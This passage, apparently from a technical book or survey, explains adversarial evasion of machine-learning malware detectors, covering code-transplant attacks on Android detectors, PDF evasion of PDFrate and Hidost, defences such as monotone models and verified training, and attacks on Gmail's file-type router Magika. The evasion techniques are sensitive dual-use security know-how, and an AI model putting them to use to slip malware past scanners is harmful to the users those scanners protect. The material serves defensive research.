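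The original Drebin detector is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It adds up one weight per string, as the early spam filters did with words, and has the same weakness. A spammer can exploit that weakness just by typing an extra word, but a malware writer has to get a harmless string into a working app without making the app look odd.

### Moving a screen from one app to another

Pierazzi and colleagues automated this work. Their attacker knows the detector's weights and copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one. Suppose the detector treats the name of a weather screen as strong evidence that an app is harmless. The attacker's software finds a harmless app with this screen and locates the command that opens the screen. It follows the code forwards from that command to collect the screen and every function the screen uses, and backwards to collect the statements that prepare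 the command's inputs. It then inserts all of this code into the malware.

The fragment brings other strings with it, and the detector may consider some of them suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the malware's original feature list and δ is the change the attacker wants, the altered app z' has the features

φ(z') = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects. In a picture η is zero, but in an app it can raise or lower the score, and the attacker can't calculate it exactly in advance because it also depends on the app that receives the fragment.

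An attacker can estimate how a code fragment will change an app's score before transplanting it. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted each fragment into a nearly empty app and recorded which strings appeared. They collected five fragments for each of the 500 strings whose weights most strongly indicated a harmless app, and rejected any fragment whose side effects outweighed its benefit. For each malicious app, the software ranks the fragments by how far they would lower the score, counting only strings that the app doesn't already have. It adds fragments in that order until the predicted score is low enough, then builds the altered app and checks the classifier's actual verdict.

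The attack had to meet the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for any attack on real objects:

- The only available transformation is to add code, so the attacker never removes anything that the malware needs.
- To preserve the malware's behaviour, the software puts the new code behind a condition that is always false, so the code never runs. It also leaves out declarations such as "this app can open PDF files", since the malware would then appear in the phone's menu whenever the user opened one.
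- To make the result plausible, the software takes its fragments from real apps and inserts them where the surrounding code is about equally complex. A fragment may add at most one permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.
- To survive preprocessing, the fragment has to withstand tools that delete code which can never run. The always-false condition is therefore an opaque predicate, a test whose outcome the attacker knows but an analysis tool can't easily work out.

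Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. The Drebin detector flagged 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set. The attack succeeded on every flagged app that the software could alter. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 33 minutes.

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the analysis software crashed, so a criminal using this prototype would succeed somewhat less often. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone. This showed that the apps still open, but they didn't test whether the apps still do harm. It is reasonable to infer that they do, because the added code never runs.

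In the journal version of this work, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) report similar success on about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. They rename the preprocessing condition "absent artifacts" and add experiments with adversarial training as a defence. They still conclude that criminals could realistically offer such alterations as a service.

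### Sec-SVM: making the attacker add more

Ambra Demontis and colleagues designed an early defence for Drebin called Sec-SVM. It limits every weight to between −k and k, so adding one string can't change an app's score by more than k. If an app scores d above the threshold, the attacker has to add at least d/k strings. With d = 2 and k = 0.25, the attacker needs at least eight, whereas against an ordinary SVM one string with a weight of −2 might be enough.

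Sec-SVM forces attackers to add more strings, over 50 on average according to Pierazzi and colleagues, but their attack still succeeded on every app that the software could alter. A single transplanted fragment can contain many strings, so the number of strings added is a poor measure of the attacker's work. Apps altered to evade Sec-SVM were about as large and complex as those altered to evade the ordinary detector. Before any attack, Sec-SVM flagged only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 69%, compared with 90% for the ordinary detector.

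In Herzog and colleagues' later tests, Sec-SVM did not help even against an attacker who inserted fragments at random. This attacker got 68.5% of detected malware past Sec-SVM and 66.8% past the original Drebin detector. Sec-SVM limits how much each harmless string can offset, but an attacker who can keep adding strings can make up for that limit by adding more of them.

### Strict and relaxed non-negative networks

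Forbidding negative weights removes this option. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tested this on DeepDrebin, a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units that Kathrin Grosse and colleagues developed. An attacker who knew the network and could add entries to the app's manifest got 96.7% of the malware past an ordinary version and none past a version without negative weights.

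Both versions missed 6.29% of malware, but the strict one had a false positive rate of 0.75%, compared with 0.21% for the ordinary one. Kouzemtchenko considers this increase insignificant, but in an app store with 100,000 harmless apps, it would mean 750 wrongly flagged apps instead of 210.

A strict network can't learn a rule such as "A and B but not C", even where the rule is useful. Kouzemtchenko therefore tried a relaxed version that allowed negative weights but penalised each one during training. The best relaxed network missed 11.15% of malware, flagged 1.71% of harmless apps, and let 18.86% of the attacks through, all worse than the strict network's results. One possible reason is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one, which gives it a large effect for a small penalty. But penalising the products instead of the weights didn't improve the results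 much.

Kouzemtchenko also tested distillation, a popular defence at the time, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network. Distillation only made it harder to calculate which features to add, and an attacker could get around this by doing the calculation on another network. In one setting, only 3.4% of attacks on a distilled network succeeded, but when Kouzemtchenko gave a distilled network malware altered to fool the ordinary one, 95.3% of it got through. This method doesn't work against a strict non-negative network, because no added feature lowers its score.

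### How harmless strings cancel harmful ones

Herzog and colleagues wanted this guarantee without making every weight in the network non-negative. Their detector, MalSets, is based on an observation about DeepDrebin's first layer. This layer stores a list of 200 numbers, w_s, for each string s in its vocabulary, and adds up the lists of all the strings S that an app contains:

r(S) = Σ w_s, summed over the strings s in S.

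They call the 200 totals channels. High values in some channels raise the score for malware, and high values in others lower it. An invented example with two channels and four strings shows what happens when an attacker adds code:

| String | Harmful channel | Harmless channel |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 3 | 0 |
| Downloads more code | 2 | 1 |
| Weather screen (added by the attacker) | −2 | 2 |
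| Calendar screen (added by the attacker) | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the score is the harmful channel minus the harmless one, and the detector flags an app at 2 or more. The malware begins with totals of 5 and 1, so it scores 4. Adding the two screens changes the totals to 2 and 5, so the score falls to −3. The app still sends text messages and downloads code, but the negative numbers have cancelled most of the evidence of this in the harmful channel.

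MalSets takes the highest number in each channel instead of the total. The malware then starts with 3 in the harmful channel and 1 in the harmless channel, so it scores 2, which is just enough for the detector to flag it. The attack leaves the harmful channel at 3, because adding a string can't lower a maximum. But the first added screen raises the harmless channel to 2, so the score falls to 1 and the detector no longer flags the malware. Adding a hundred more screens like these would not lower the score any further.

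The remaining weakness is the last layer, which subtracts the harmless channel. MalSets therefore has a monotone last layer, with no negative weights. If the harmful channel has a weight of 1 and the harmless one a weight of 0.1, the malware scores 3.1 before the attack and 3.2 after it:

| Version | Channels before | Score before | Channels after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, ordinary last layer | 5 and 1 | 4 | 2 and 5 | −3 |
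| Maximum, ordinary last layer | 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Maximum, monotone last layer | 3 and 1 | 3.1 | 3 and 2 | 3.2 |

In general, if wⱼ is the last layer's weight for channel j, adding a code fragment o to an app changes its score by

Σ wⱼ · max(0, rⱼ(o) − rⱼ(S)).

No term in this sum is negative, so the score can't fall whatever the attacker adds.

MalConv also takes maxima, but inserted bytes can change what its windows contain. MalSets processes each string separately, so an added string doesn't affect the numbers for the others. It resembles the spam filter of Jorgensen and colleagues that judged a message by its worst part, but MalSets treats each string as a separate part, so harmless text can't dilute a suspicious string.

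The last layer also causes false positives. A harmless messaging app with the same four strings would score 3.2 too, whereas the ordinary last layer would have given it a score of 1 and let it through.

### Reading strings that did not exist during training

A fixed vocabulary also becomes outdated, because app developers constantly invent new names and web addresses. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not appear in the training year. A vocabulary of 10,000 strings covered only 27% of the median app's strings in the test period, and the detector ignored the rest.

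MalSets uses a text encoder from OpenAI to convert each string into 3,072 numbers, which a small neural network reduces to 200 channels. This network can have negative weights because it processes one string at a time. Since the encoder accepts any text, a new string counts as evidence from the day it first appears, especially if it resembles one in the training data.

Herzog and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple method that converts short sequences of letters into numbers and has learned nothing about language. A version of MalSets with an ordinary last layer did about equally well with either. The benefit therefore probably comes from taking all the strings into account, and perhaps from recognising similar spellings, rather than from understanding language.

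A monotone detector benefits particularly from using more strings. If a harmless app contains every string that a malicious one does, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. This seems to affect 32% of the malware with the 10,000-string vocabulary, but only 3% when the detector uses every string.

### Thirty months of apps and five attackers

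Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets and twelve existing detectors on 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and about one in ten apps met this threshold. They trained every detector on the apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 to choose settings, and reported results for the remaining 30 months. Each month, they updated the detectors with correct labels for 400 new apps, usually those the detectors had classified with the least confidence.

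Five attackers could each add up to 100 fragments to an app, from a collection of 33,280. They differed in what they knew and how they chose. The last column shows how much of the detected malware they got past the detectors that were not monotone, on average:

| Attacker | How he chooses fragments | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | At random, knowing nothing about the detector | 62.3% |
| Informed | At random among those that add a string the detector reads | 82.8% |
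| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's scores | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping those that lower the score | 89.5% |
| White-box | The fragment that lowers the score most, using the model itself | 96.4% |

An attacker who knows nothing about a detector can thus get most of his malware past it by inserting enough code from ordinary apps, so keeping the model secret would not prevent this.

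Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack evaded every existing non-monotone detector at least 95.7% of the time, except RAMDA, which it evaded 64.4% of the time. RAMDA also flags apps with unusual combinations of features, and the added fragments may have made some of the malware look unusual. The white-box attack also got 96.5% of malware past a version of MalSets with an ordinary last layer. No attack got past any monotone detector.

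Herzog and colleagues measured overall performance by F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious apps flagged, FP the number of false positives, and FN the number of false negatives. A perfect detector scores 100 on the scale used here. The table gives the F1 of some of the detectors without an attack and in three versions of the white-box attack. In one version, the attacked apps never enter the training data. In another they do, and the attacker stops as soon as an app passes as harmless. The persistent attacker goes on until the detector is so confident in its wrong verdict that it is unlikely to select the app for labelling.

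| Detector | No attack | Attack, not in training data | Attack, in training data | Persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| TIF | 39.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| MalSets, ordinary last layer | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
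| Drebin, non-negative | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin, non-negative | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The monotone detectors' scores don't change, probably because the attacker finds no fragments that lower the score and leaves the app as it is.

### Is MalSets good enough to use?

An F1 of 38.4 is low. About 9.5% of the apps in the test period were malicious, so a program that flagged every app would score about 17, which is still more than the fully non-negative DeepDrebin achieved. The scores are low partly because malware changes over time. MalSets had an F1 of 76.9 in the first half of 2022, just after its training year, but averaged half that over the next 30 months, despite the monthly labels. Change in the apps therefore lowered MalSets' F1 far more than any of the five attackers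 did.

Time may also help explain why Kouzemtchenko's strict network looked so much better. If his test set had the same share of malware as the whole collection, the network's error rates correspond to an F1 of about 89. But he used a different collection, with a much larger vocabulary of 545,333 strings, so ageing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Among the monotone detectors, MalSets is clearly ahead of the older designs. Making the detectors monotone reduced F1 by 20% for MalSets, 23% for the linear Drebin detector, 37% for the boosted trees and 65% for DeepDrebin. Herzog and colleagues adapted the boosted trees from the Windows detector of Incer and colleagues. Drebin lost fewer points than MalSets (6.9 compared with 9.7), but it started with a lower F1.

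It is less clear which part of the design is responsible for these results. When Herzog and colleagues switched back from maxima to sums but kept the monotone last layer, F1 fell only to 36.3 and the attacks still failed. Sums were safe here because the small network in MalSets never outputs a negative number, whereas the lists in the example contained some. The text encoder was not essential either. A monotone version without it, which took the maximum over a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 strings, scored 40.5, more than MalSets itself, although its confidence less reliably indicated which verdicts were correct. The training method also mattered, since MalSets scored 65.8 instead of 76.9 in the first half of 2022 when trained with DeepDrebin's settings.

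When nobody attacks, DRMD and TIF, two recent detectors designed to cope with changes in malware, do better than the monotone version of MalSets, and the version with an ordinary last layer does better still. Whether the monotone version is worth using depends on how many attackers there are and whether the operator can learn from them. The ordinary version drops from 48.1 to 2.3 if attacked apps never reach the training data, but recovers to 36.7 if they do, and the monotone version's guarantee then adds less than two points. Against the persistent attacker the difference is eight points, because he avoids producing the uncertain cases that analysts would label.

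These comparisons assume that every malware writer attacks. If only a few do, and analysts regularly label their apps, the ordinary version would probably catch more malware overall. It may not recover if attackers change methods, though, since the attacker in these comparisons used the same one throughout. The results for random fragments also show that the attack is easy, so an operator shouldn't count on attackers remaining rare.

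The monotone detectors' perfect record adds little to the proof behind them. Herzog and colleagues combined the malware's own strings with a precomputed list of the strings that each fragment adds, rather than building the altered apps. The malware's original strings therefore always remained, as the proof assumes, so no attack could have succeeded. In a real transplant, as Pierazzi and colleagues point out, the software may have to resolve conflicts between names. If it did so by renaming part of the malware, an original string would disappear and the score might fall. The same shortcut makes the results for the other detectors approximate, since some apps might break when 100 fragments are inserted.

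Pierazzi and colleagues also suggest inserting a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app, instead of harmless code into a malicious one. A monotone detector offers some protection against this because nothing in the harmless app can offset the strings that the malicious code adds. But detection is not guaranteed if those strings alone are not enough to trigger it.

Most importantly, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who removes strings. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model, though they accept that both are feasible. A developer could encrypt a web address so that it becomes readable only when the app runs, and Drebin would miss it because it never runs the app. A monotone score can fall when any string is removed, so monotonicity doesn't make MalSets robust to the removal of harmless features, although Herzog and colleagues claim it does.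 In the example, the score would go from 3.2 back to 3.1 if the attacker took the weather and calendar screens out again. Pierazzi and colleagues left obfuscation out of their attack because antivirus companies often treat it as suspicious in itself. As with packing on Windows, this suspicion discourages attackers only as long as few honest developers obfuscate their apps.

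## PDF malware: when the attacker can also delete

Monotone detectors resist attackers who only add content, but Herzog and colleagues note that attacks on detectors for files other than Android apps also involve deletion. PDFs are the clearest example. A malicious PDF typically contains a script that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader, and much of the rest of the file plays no part in the attack.

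A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Anyone who starts at the root object and follows the references gets a tree. A simplified malicious file might look like this:

- /Root
  - /Pages (the visible pages)
  - /Metadata (author, title and dates)
  - /OpenAction (what the reader does on opening the file)
    - /JS (the script with the exploit)

The attacker needs the script and something that starts it. He can insert pages from a harmless report, delete the metadata or replace the visible page. He can even delete some of the information about the script, such as its stated length. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that many PDF readers can do without the length. If the presence of any of these parts raises a detector's score, the attacker can lower the score by deleting that part, even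 if the model is monotone.

### Fooling PDFrate by insertion

The first attack on a deployed PDF detector used only insertion. It targeted PDFrate, an online service that searches a file's raw bytes for keywords and other patterns. PDFrate uses these to calculate 202 features, such as the number of pages and the length of the author's name. A thousand decision trees then classify the file, and its score is the share of trees that classify it as malicious.

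*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) uses a difference in how PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers process a file. An ordinary reader starts at the end, where a short section called the trailer gives the location of an index of the file's objects. It then jumps to the index and ignores anything between the index and the trailer. PDFrate reads the whole file, so dummy text in this gap changes the features it extracts without affecting the exploit.

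Inserting the dummy text could set 35 features to almost any value and increase another 33. It could also lower a feature, because PDFrate tends to use the last author name it finds, so adding a three-letter name after a ten-letter one reduces the recorded length from ten to three. A monotone model with these features would therefore have been vulnerable even to an attacker who only added text.

For each malicious file, the attacker picked 30 harmless documents and tried to copy as many of each document's feature values as possible. The attacker then compared the results on a separate detector and submitted only the best one to PDFrate. All 100 malicious files came from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made evasion harder. Yet even when the attacker knew only the features, the files' scores fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. Knowing the training data and the type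 of model as well lowered the median to about 28%. PDFrate's designers set no threshold, but at the commonly used 50%, more than half of the altered files would have passed.

An operator who knows about the gap can easily check it for dummy text. Šrndić and Laskov think an attacker could hide the changes by rewriting the file's existing content, at a greater risk of breaking the exploit. They also tested a proposal by PDFrate's designers to include disguised malware in the training data. This defence worked when the attacker used exactly the expected disguise, but detection fell below 10% against other disguises.

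### Searching for edits that work

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) also lets the attacker delete and replace parts of the PDF. The attacker finds suitable edits by trial and error, so he only needs to see the detector's score for each attempt and doesn't need to understand its features.

The search starts with 48 randomly altered copies of a malicious file and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, every object has a 10% chance of an edit that deletes it, replaces it or inserts another object after it. The new objects come from three harmless PDFs. The software obtains each copy's score and opens the copy in a sandbox with an old version of Adobe's reader. If the copy contacts the same internet addresses as the original, the exploit still works. The best working copies go on to the next round, and the software replaces broken copies with the original or an earlier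 success. It also saves successful series of edits and tries them first on the next file.

The sandbox makes deletion practical. The attacker can't easily predict which deletions will break an exploit, but he can test each copy in the sandbox and discard the broken ones. This enforces one of the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues later set for realistic attacks, that the malicious behaviour must survive.

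Xu and colleagues reported that all 500 of their files evaded both a local copy of PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost. The search against PDFrate took about a week on one desktop computer. Inserting a single page was enough for 155 files, while the hardest needed as many as 354 edits. In one example, adding a few pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43.

The result for Hidost was more surprising, because its designers had built it to resist evasion. Hidost records which of 6,087 common paths, such as /OpenAction/JS, appear in a file's tree. Its designers had tested it against what they considered the strongest possible attack, which raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu and colleagues argue that such tests underestimated attackers by assuming they could only insert content.

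The 100% success rate against Hidost was too high, however. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that the attack software had calculated some features incorrectly. After the correction, it got 84 of 100 test files past the same version of Hidost and 98 past a newer version, which merges similar paths into 961 features.

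### What the exploit can't do without

Tong and colleagues asked which features an attacker has to leave alone. They call a feature conserved if changing it by itself breaks the exploit. They identified these features in three steps:

1. They deleted each object of a malicious file in turn and opened the result in a sandbox. If the file was still malicious, the feature was not conserved.
2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and tested again, since a replacement may work where a deletion doesn't.
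3. They combined the results from many files. They dropped a feature if the files that could do without it were at least three times as numerous as the files that needed it.

For the older version of Hidost, this left eight features out of 6,087. Seven are /Names, /OpenAction and paths below these two, such as /OpenAction/JS, and the eighth is /Pages.

A conserved feature needn't be suspicious. Harmless documents also have a /Pages entry, but deleting it from a malicious one can stop the script from running. Other features identify malware well but are easy to change. For example, malware writers often leave the author's name blank, but they could start filling it in at any time. When Tong and colleagues instead chose eight features by statistical usefulness, only three were conserved, and Xu and colleagues' attack usually got past the resulting detector.

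A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted the attack on every test file. But at a false positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of ordinary malware, far too much for practical use. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to restrict a simulated attacker during training. If x_M is the feature list of a malicious file, this attacker looks for the list x that minimises

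f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)², with xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

Here f is the detector's score and λ sets the penalty for each change. They add the resulting lists to the training data as malware, retrain, and repeat, much as Li and Vorobeychik did for spam. Without the condition on conserved features, the attacker can remove the script itself. The training data may then contain examples labeled as malware that look just like harmless documents, and the detector can't learn to flag them without flagging harmless documents too.

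The table shows the percentage of 100 test files with which Xu and colleagues' attack failed:

| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened against arbitrary changes | Same, conserved features fixed | Hardened against the attack itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, older version | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost, newer version | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate copy | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFrate copy, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

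Holding the conserved features fixed made Hidost much better at resisting the attack. It also reduced the loss in detection at false positive rates below 1%, which had been noticeable with hardening against arbitrary changes. Once Tong and colleagues had replaced the counts in their PDFrate copy with yes-or-no features, it resisted every attempt even without hardening, perhaps because adding pages to a file doesn't change whether it has any.

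Detectors hardened against Xu and colleagues' attack often failed against other attacks. MalGAN, a method that only adds features, got every file past most of them but none past the detectors hardened with conserved features. It worked on feature lists, though, and produced no actual PDFs. In another test, the researchers wrote keywords such as /JavaScript as numeric codes, which PDF readers decode but the PDFrate copy did not. This hid the conserved features and defeated a detector that used only those features, but the hardened detector that used all the features still caught 98% of the files. Tong and colleagues found this surprising and don't fully explain it.

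Their search for conserved features changes one object at a time, so it can misclassify a replaceable feature as conserved. Suppose a script starts from /OpenAction. Deleting that object breaks the exploit, so the feature appears conserved, but the attacker may be able to move the script to /Names and start it from there. A feature that records a script anywhere in the file would survive the move. It would be similar to the sums of interchangeable function calls that ERDALT learns for Windows programs.

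### Proofs for whole branches

Chen and colleagues wanted proofs that cover deletion as well as insertion. They measure an attacker's changes by subtree distance, the number of branches directly under the root that differ between two files. For the small tree at the start of this section:

| Change | Subtree distance |
|---|---|
| Insert 300 pages under /Pages | 1 |
| Delete /Metadata | 1 |
| Do both | 2 |
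| Move the script from /OpenAction to a new /Names branch | 2 |

The first two changes are both easy for an attacker, but their sizes under a norm would differ greatly, because edits under /Pages can alter up to 1,195 of the detector's features and edits under /Metadata at most four.

To prove that a detector resists every insertion in a branch, Chen and colleagues treat each feature the attacker could switch on as a range from 0 to 1. They then calculate the lowest and highest value each unit of the neural network could have. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a is 1 and b can be anything from 0 to 1, its value lies between 1 and 2. Repeating this through to the output gives a lower limit on the score after any permitted change. Training minimises the ordinary error plus the error in this worst case. The limit is cautious, so the method fails to prove robustness for some files that no attacker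 could disguise.

They trained on about 13,000 PDFs. The last four columns of the table show the percentage of 3,416 malicious test files for which the detector provably resists every change of the stated kind:

| Detector | Accuracy | False positives | Delete in one branch | Insert in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95% | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
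| Adversarial training | 99.92% | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Monotone trees | 99.04% | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Verified, one branch | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Verified, one branch and insertion anywhere | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

The ordinary network resists deletion fairly well but has no proven resistance to insertion. It may flag many files because they lack things that harmless documents contain, in which case deleting more would not help the attacker. Adversarial training appeared to make the network resistant to insertion, since an automated attack confined to one branch failed on 84.6% of files. But this resistance was not proven for any file, so a better attack might have succeeded.

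Training for one-branch changes raised the false positive rate from 0.07% to 0.56%, or from about two to about 15 of the 2,698 harmless test files. This eightfold increase would matter to a service that scans millions of documents.

The monotone trees' 7.7% for deletion makes them look worse than they are, because the permitted changes include deleting the branch that contains the exploit, after which passing the file is correct. Tests on working malware give a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues wrote an attack that moves the exploit to a different starting point and deletes the original. It got every file past the monotone trees with at most ten changed features. The monotone guarantee doesn't apply to this attack because it combines deletion with insertion.

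The detector verified for one-branch changes was harder to evade, but an improved version of Xu and colleagues' search eventually got every file past it. The search had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. As with Sec-SVM, the number of changes is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because software makes them. Evading each detector took at most two weeks, and a determined criminal could spend that long if he had unlimited access to the scores. A search designed for the detector in the last row still failed on 44% of files after three weeks, but it had got stuck, and Chen and colleagues expect that an improved search could do better.

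### Does training on unrealistic attacks help?

Chen and colleagues also attacked the feature lists directly. On average, the detectors withstood this attack on fewer than 1% of files. When they turned the altered lists into real PDFs, the attack failed on 94% of them, often because the edits had broken the exploit. Testing with unrealistic attacks can give a badly wrong estimate of a detector's security, but such attacks might still be useful for training because they are much easier to produce.

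At the University of Luxembourg, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this in three applications. They hardened classifiers with realistic or unrealistic attacks and then attacked them realistically. The table shows the percentage of attacked items that the classifiers still got right, with one of three datasets each for text and for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers:

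| Application | Realistic attack | Not hardened | Hardened with unrealistic attacks | Hardened with realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Synonyms | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic | Feasible changes to traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | Edited program files | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic attack changed single letters, such as turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading tool caught 87% of these changes and only 7% of the synonyms. But whether misspellings are unrealistic depends on the application, since spammers have used them for decades.

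For botnets, the unrealistic attack broke rules that hold for real traffic. For example, total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of the attack's examples could have occurred, yet training on them worked perfectly. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the amount of data sent through a port botnets often use, so training against one also protected against the other.

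For Windows malware, the unrealistic attacks did not help, even with 6,000 training examples instead of 1,500. An attack that respected some of the relationships between features did not help either. Had the unrealistic attacks worked, they would have saved time, because the fastest took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic attack took 45 seconds.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how realistic and unrealistic attacks change an item's features. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes, which is 1 if two attacks change the features in the same proportions and 0 if the changes are unrelated. The similarity averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware attack also moved files about 2,000 times as far in feature space as the unrealistic ones. This explanation is plausible but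 rests on only three applications. Designers also can't use it to decide in advance whether unrealistic examples will be enough, because measuring the similarity requires some realistic attacks.

The PDF results suggest that whether training on arbitrary changes protects a detector depends on its features as well as the application. Such training fully protected Tong and colleagues' copy of PDFrate against Xu and colleagues' attack but only partly protected Hidost, although both detect the same malware. Training on realistic attacks has limits too. In the Luxembourg study, training on one synonym attack also helped against another, but the malware detector was tested only against the attack it had trained on. Tong and colleagues' detectors did well in that kind of test but failed against MalGAN, so the Luxembourg study's 95.2% may not carry over to other attacks. A designer who can generate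 only a few realistic examples would do better to keep some of them, from more than one attack, for testing.

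## Gmail's attachment scanning: attacking the step before the detector

Researchers tested the PDF detectors in the previous section by giving them PDFs directly. In a large email service, another program must first identify an attachment as a PDF. If it gets the file type wrong, the PDF detector never receives the attachment, so the detector's robustness doesn't help.

Gmail relies partly on a small neural network called Magika for this step. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025, Milad Nasr and nine colleagues at Google attacked Magika and then worked with Google's engineers to defend it. Seven of the ten had also co-written the original Magika paper. They had access and permission that outside researchers seldom get, but their study is not an independent test.

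### How an attachment reaches a scanner

The most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, and many specialise in one kind of file. Gmail therefore works in stages:

1. A fast scanner looks for patterns of known malware.
2. If it finds none, several file-type classifiers, including Magika, work out what kind of file the attachment is.
3. The file goes to one or more scanners for that type, such as those for PDFs or Windows programs.

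The slides *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* also show a decision engine and a policy engine after the scanners, and sandboxes that supplement them when needed.

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The network gives a probability for each of 113 file types and takes about 6 milliseconds per file on one processor. If no type reaches its confidence threshold, Magika returns a generic label such as "unknown". Its average F1 was 99% on a test set with about equal numbers of each type.

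Magika makes Gmail safer when nobody is attacking Magika itself. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that every day it sends the Microsoft Office document scanners several million files that older methods would not have sent there. They also warn that attackers might evade it, although they think it could be difficult to change a file enough to do so and still have it open.

A simple calculation shows how much the scanners depend on this step. Let r be the share of malicious files that go to the right scanner, d the share of those that it catches, and e the share that a wrong scanner catches. The system then catches

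r·d + (1 − r)·e.

With invented values of r = 0.99, d = 0.9 and e = 0.1, it catches 89% of malware. If an attack lowers r to 0.1, it catches only 18%, and replacing the right scanner with a perfect one (d = 1) would raise this to 19%. Even a monotone detector, like those Microsoft added to Defender, offers no guarantee for files it never receives.

### What the attacker wants from the router

The attacker only has to make his malware look like another type of file, not make it look harmless. With 113 types, he has 112 wrong ones to choose from, though not all of them help him. For example, a modern Word document is a ZIP archive, so a scanner for archives might still find the malware inside it.

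Honest users want their attachments to arrive and rarely think about file types. Gmail prohibits program attachments, so it may block an honest user's document if it misidentifies the file as a program.

The attacker's file must still open on the recipient's computer, which uses its own rules to decide what type the file is. He can exploit any difference between those rules and Gmail's, much as the attack on PDFrate exploited a difference between a detector and a PDF reader. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov used such differences against 36 antivirus scanners. They disguised the file type or structure without changing the malicious code, and every scanner missed viruses that it had recognised before. Some of their attacks also got past Gmail's scanner, though they knew nothing about it. Scanners at the time mostly used handwritten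 rules, so the weakness is older than Magika and doesn't come from machine learning alone.

### Why a monotone router would not work

A monotone malware detector works because it outputs a single score for how harmful a file looks. A router like Magika instead gives each file type a probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so a change that makes a file look more like a spreadsheet must make it look less like something else.

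Suppose a designer nevertheless required that none of these probabilities may fall when a feature rises. If x ≤ x', then

pₖ(x) ≤ pₖ(x') for every type k.

But both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so none of them can rise either. Adding features could then never change the router's output. Any list of yes-or-no features can be built by adding features to an empty list, so the router would produce the same output for every file.

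A designer could instead train a separate monotone detector for each file type and send the file to every scanner whose type might apply. An attacker who adds features could then only trigger more scans. But this would give up much of the computation the router is meant to save, and it would offer no guarantee against an attacker who replaces bytes.

### How few bytes had to change

Attackers could have white-box knowledge of Magika in practice, because Google had published the model and used the same parameters in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the parameters were the same and confirmed it by sending sample files through Gmail.

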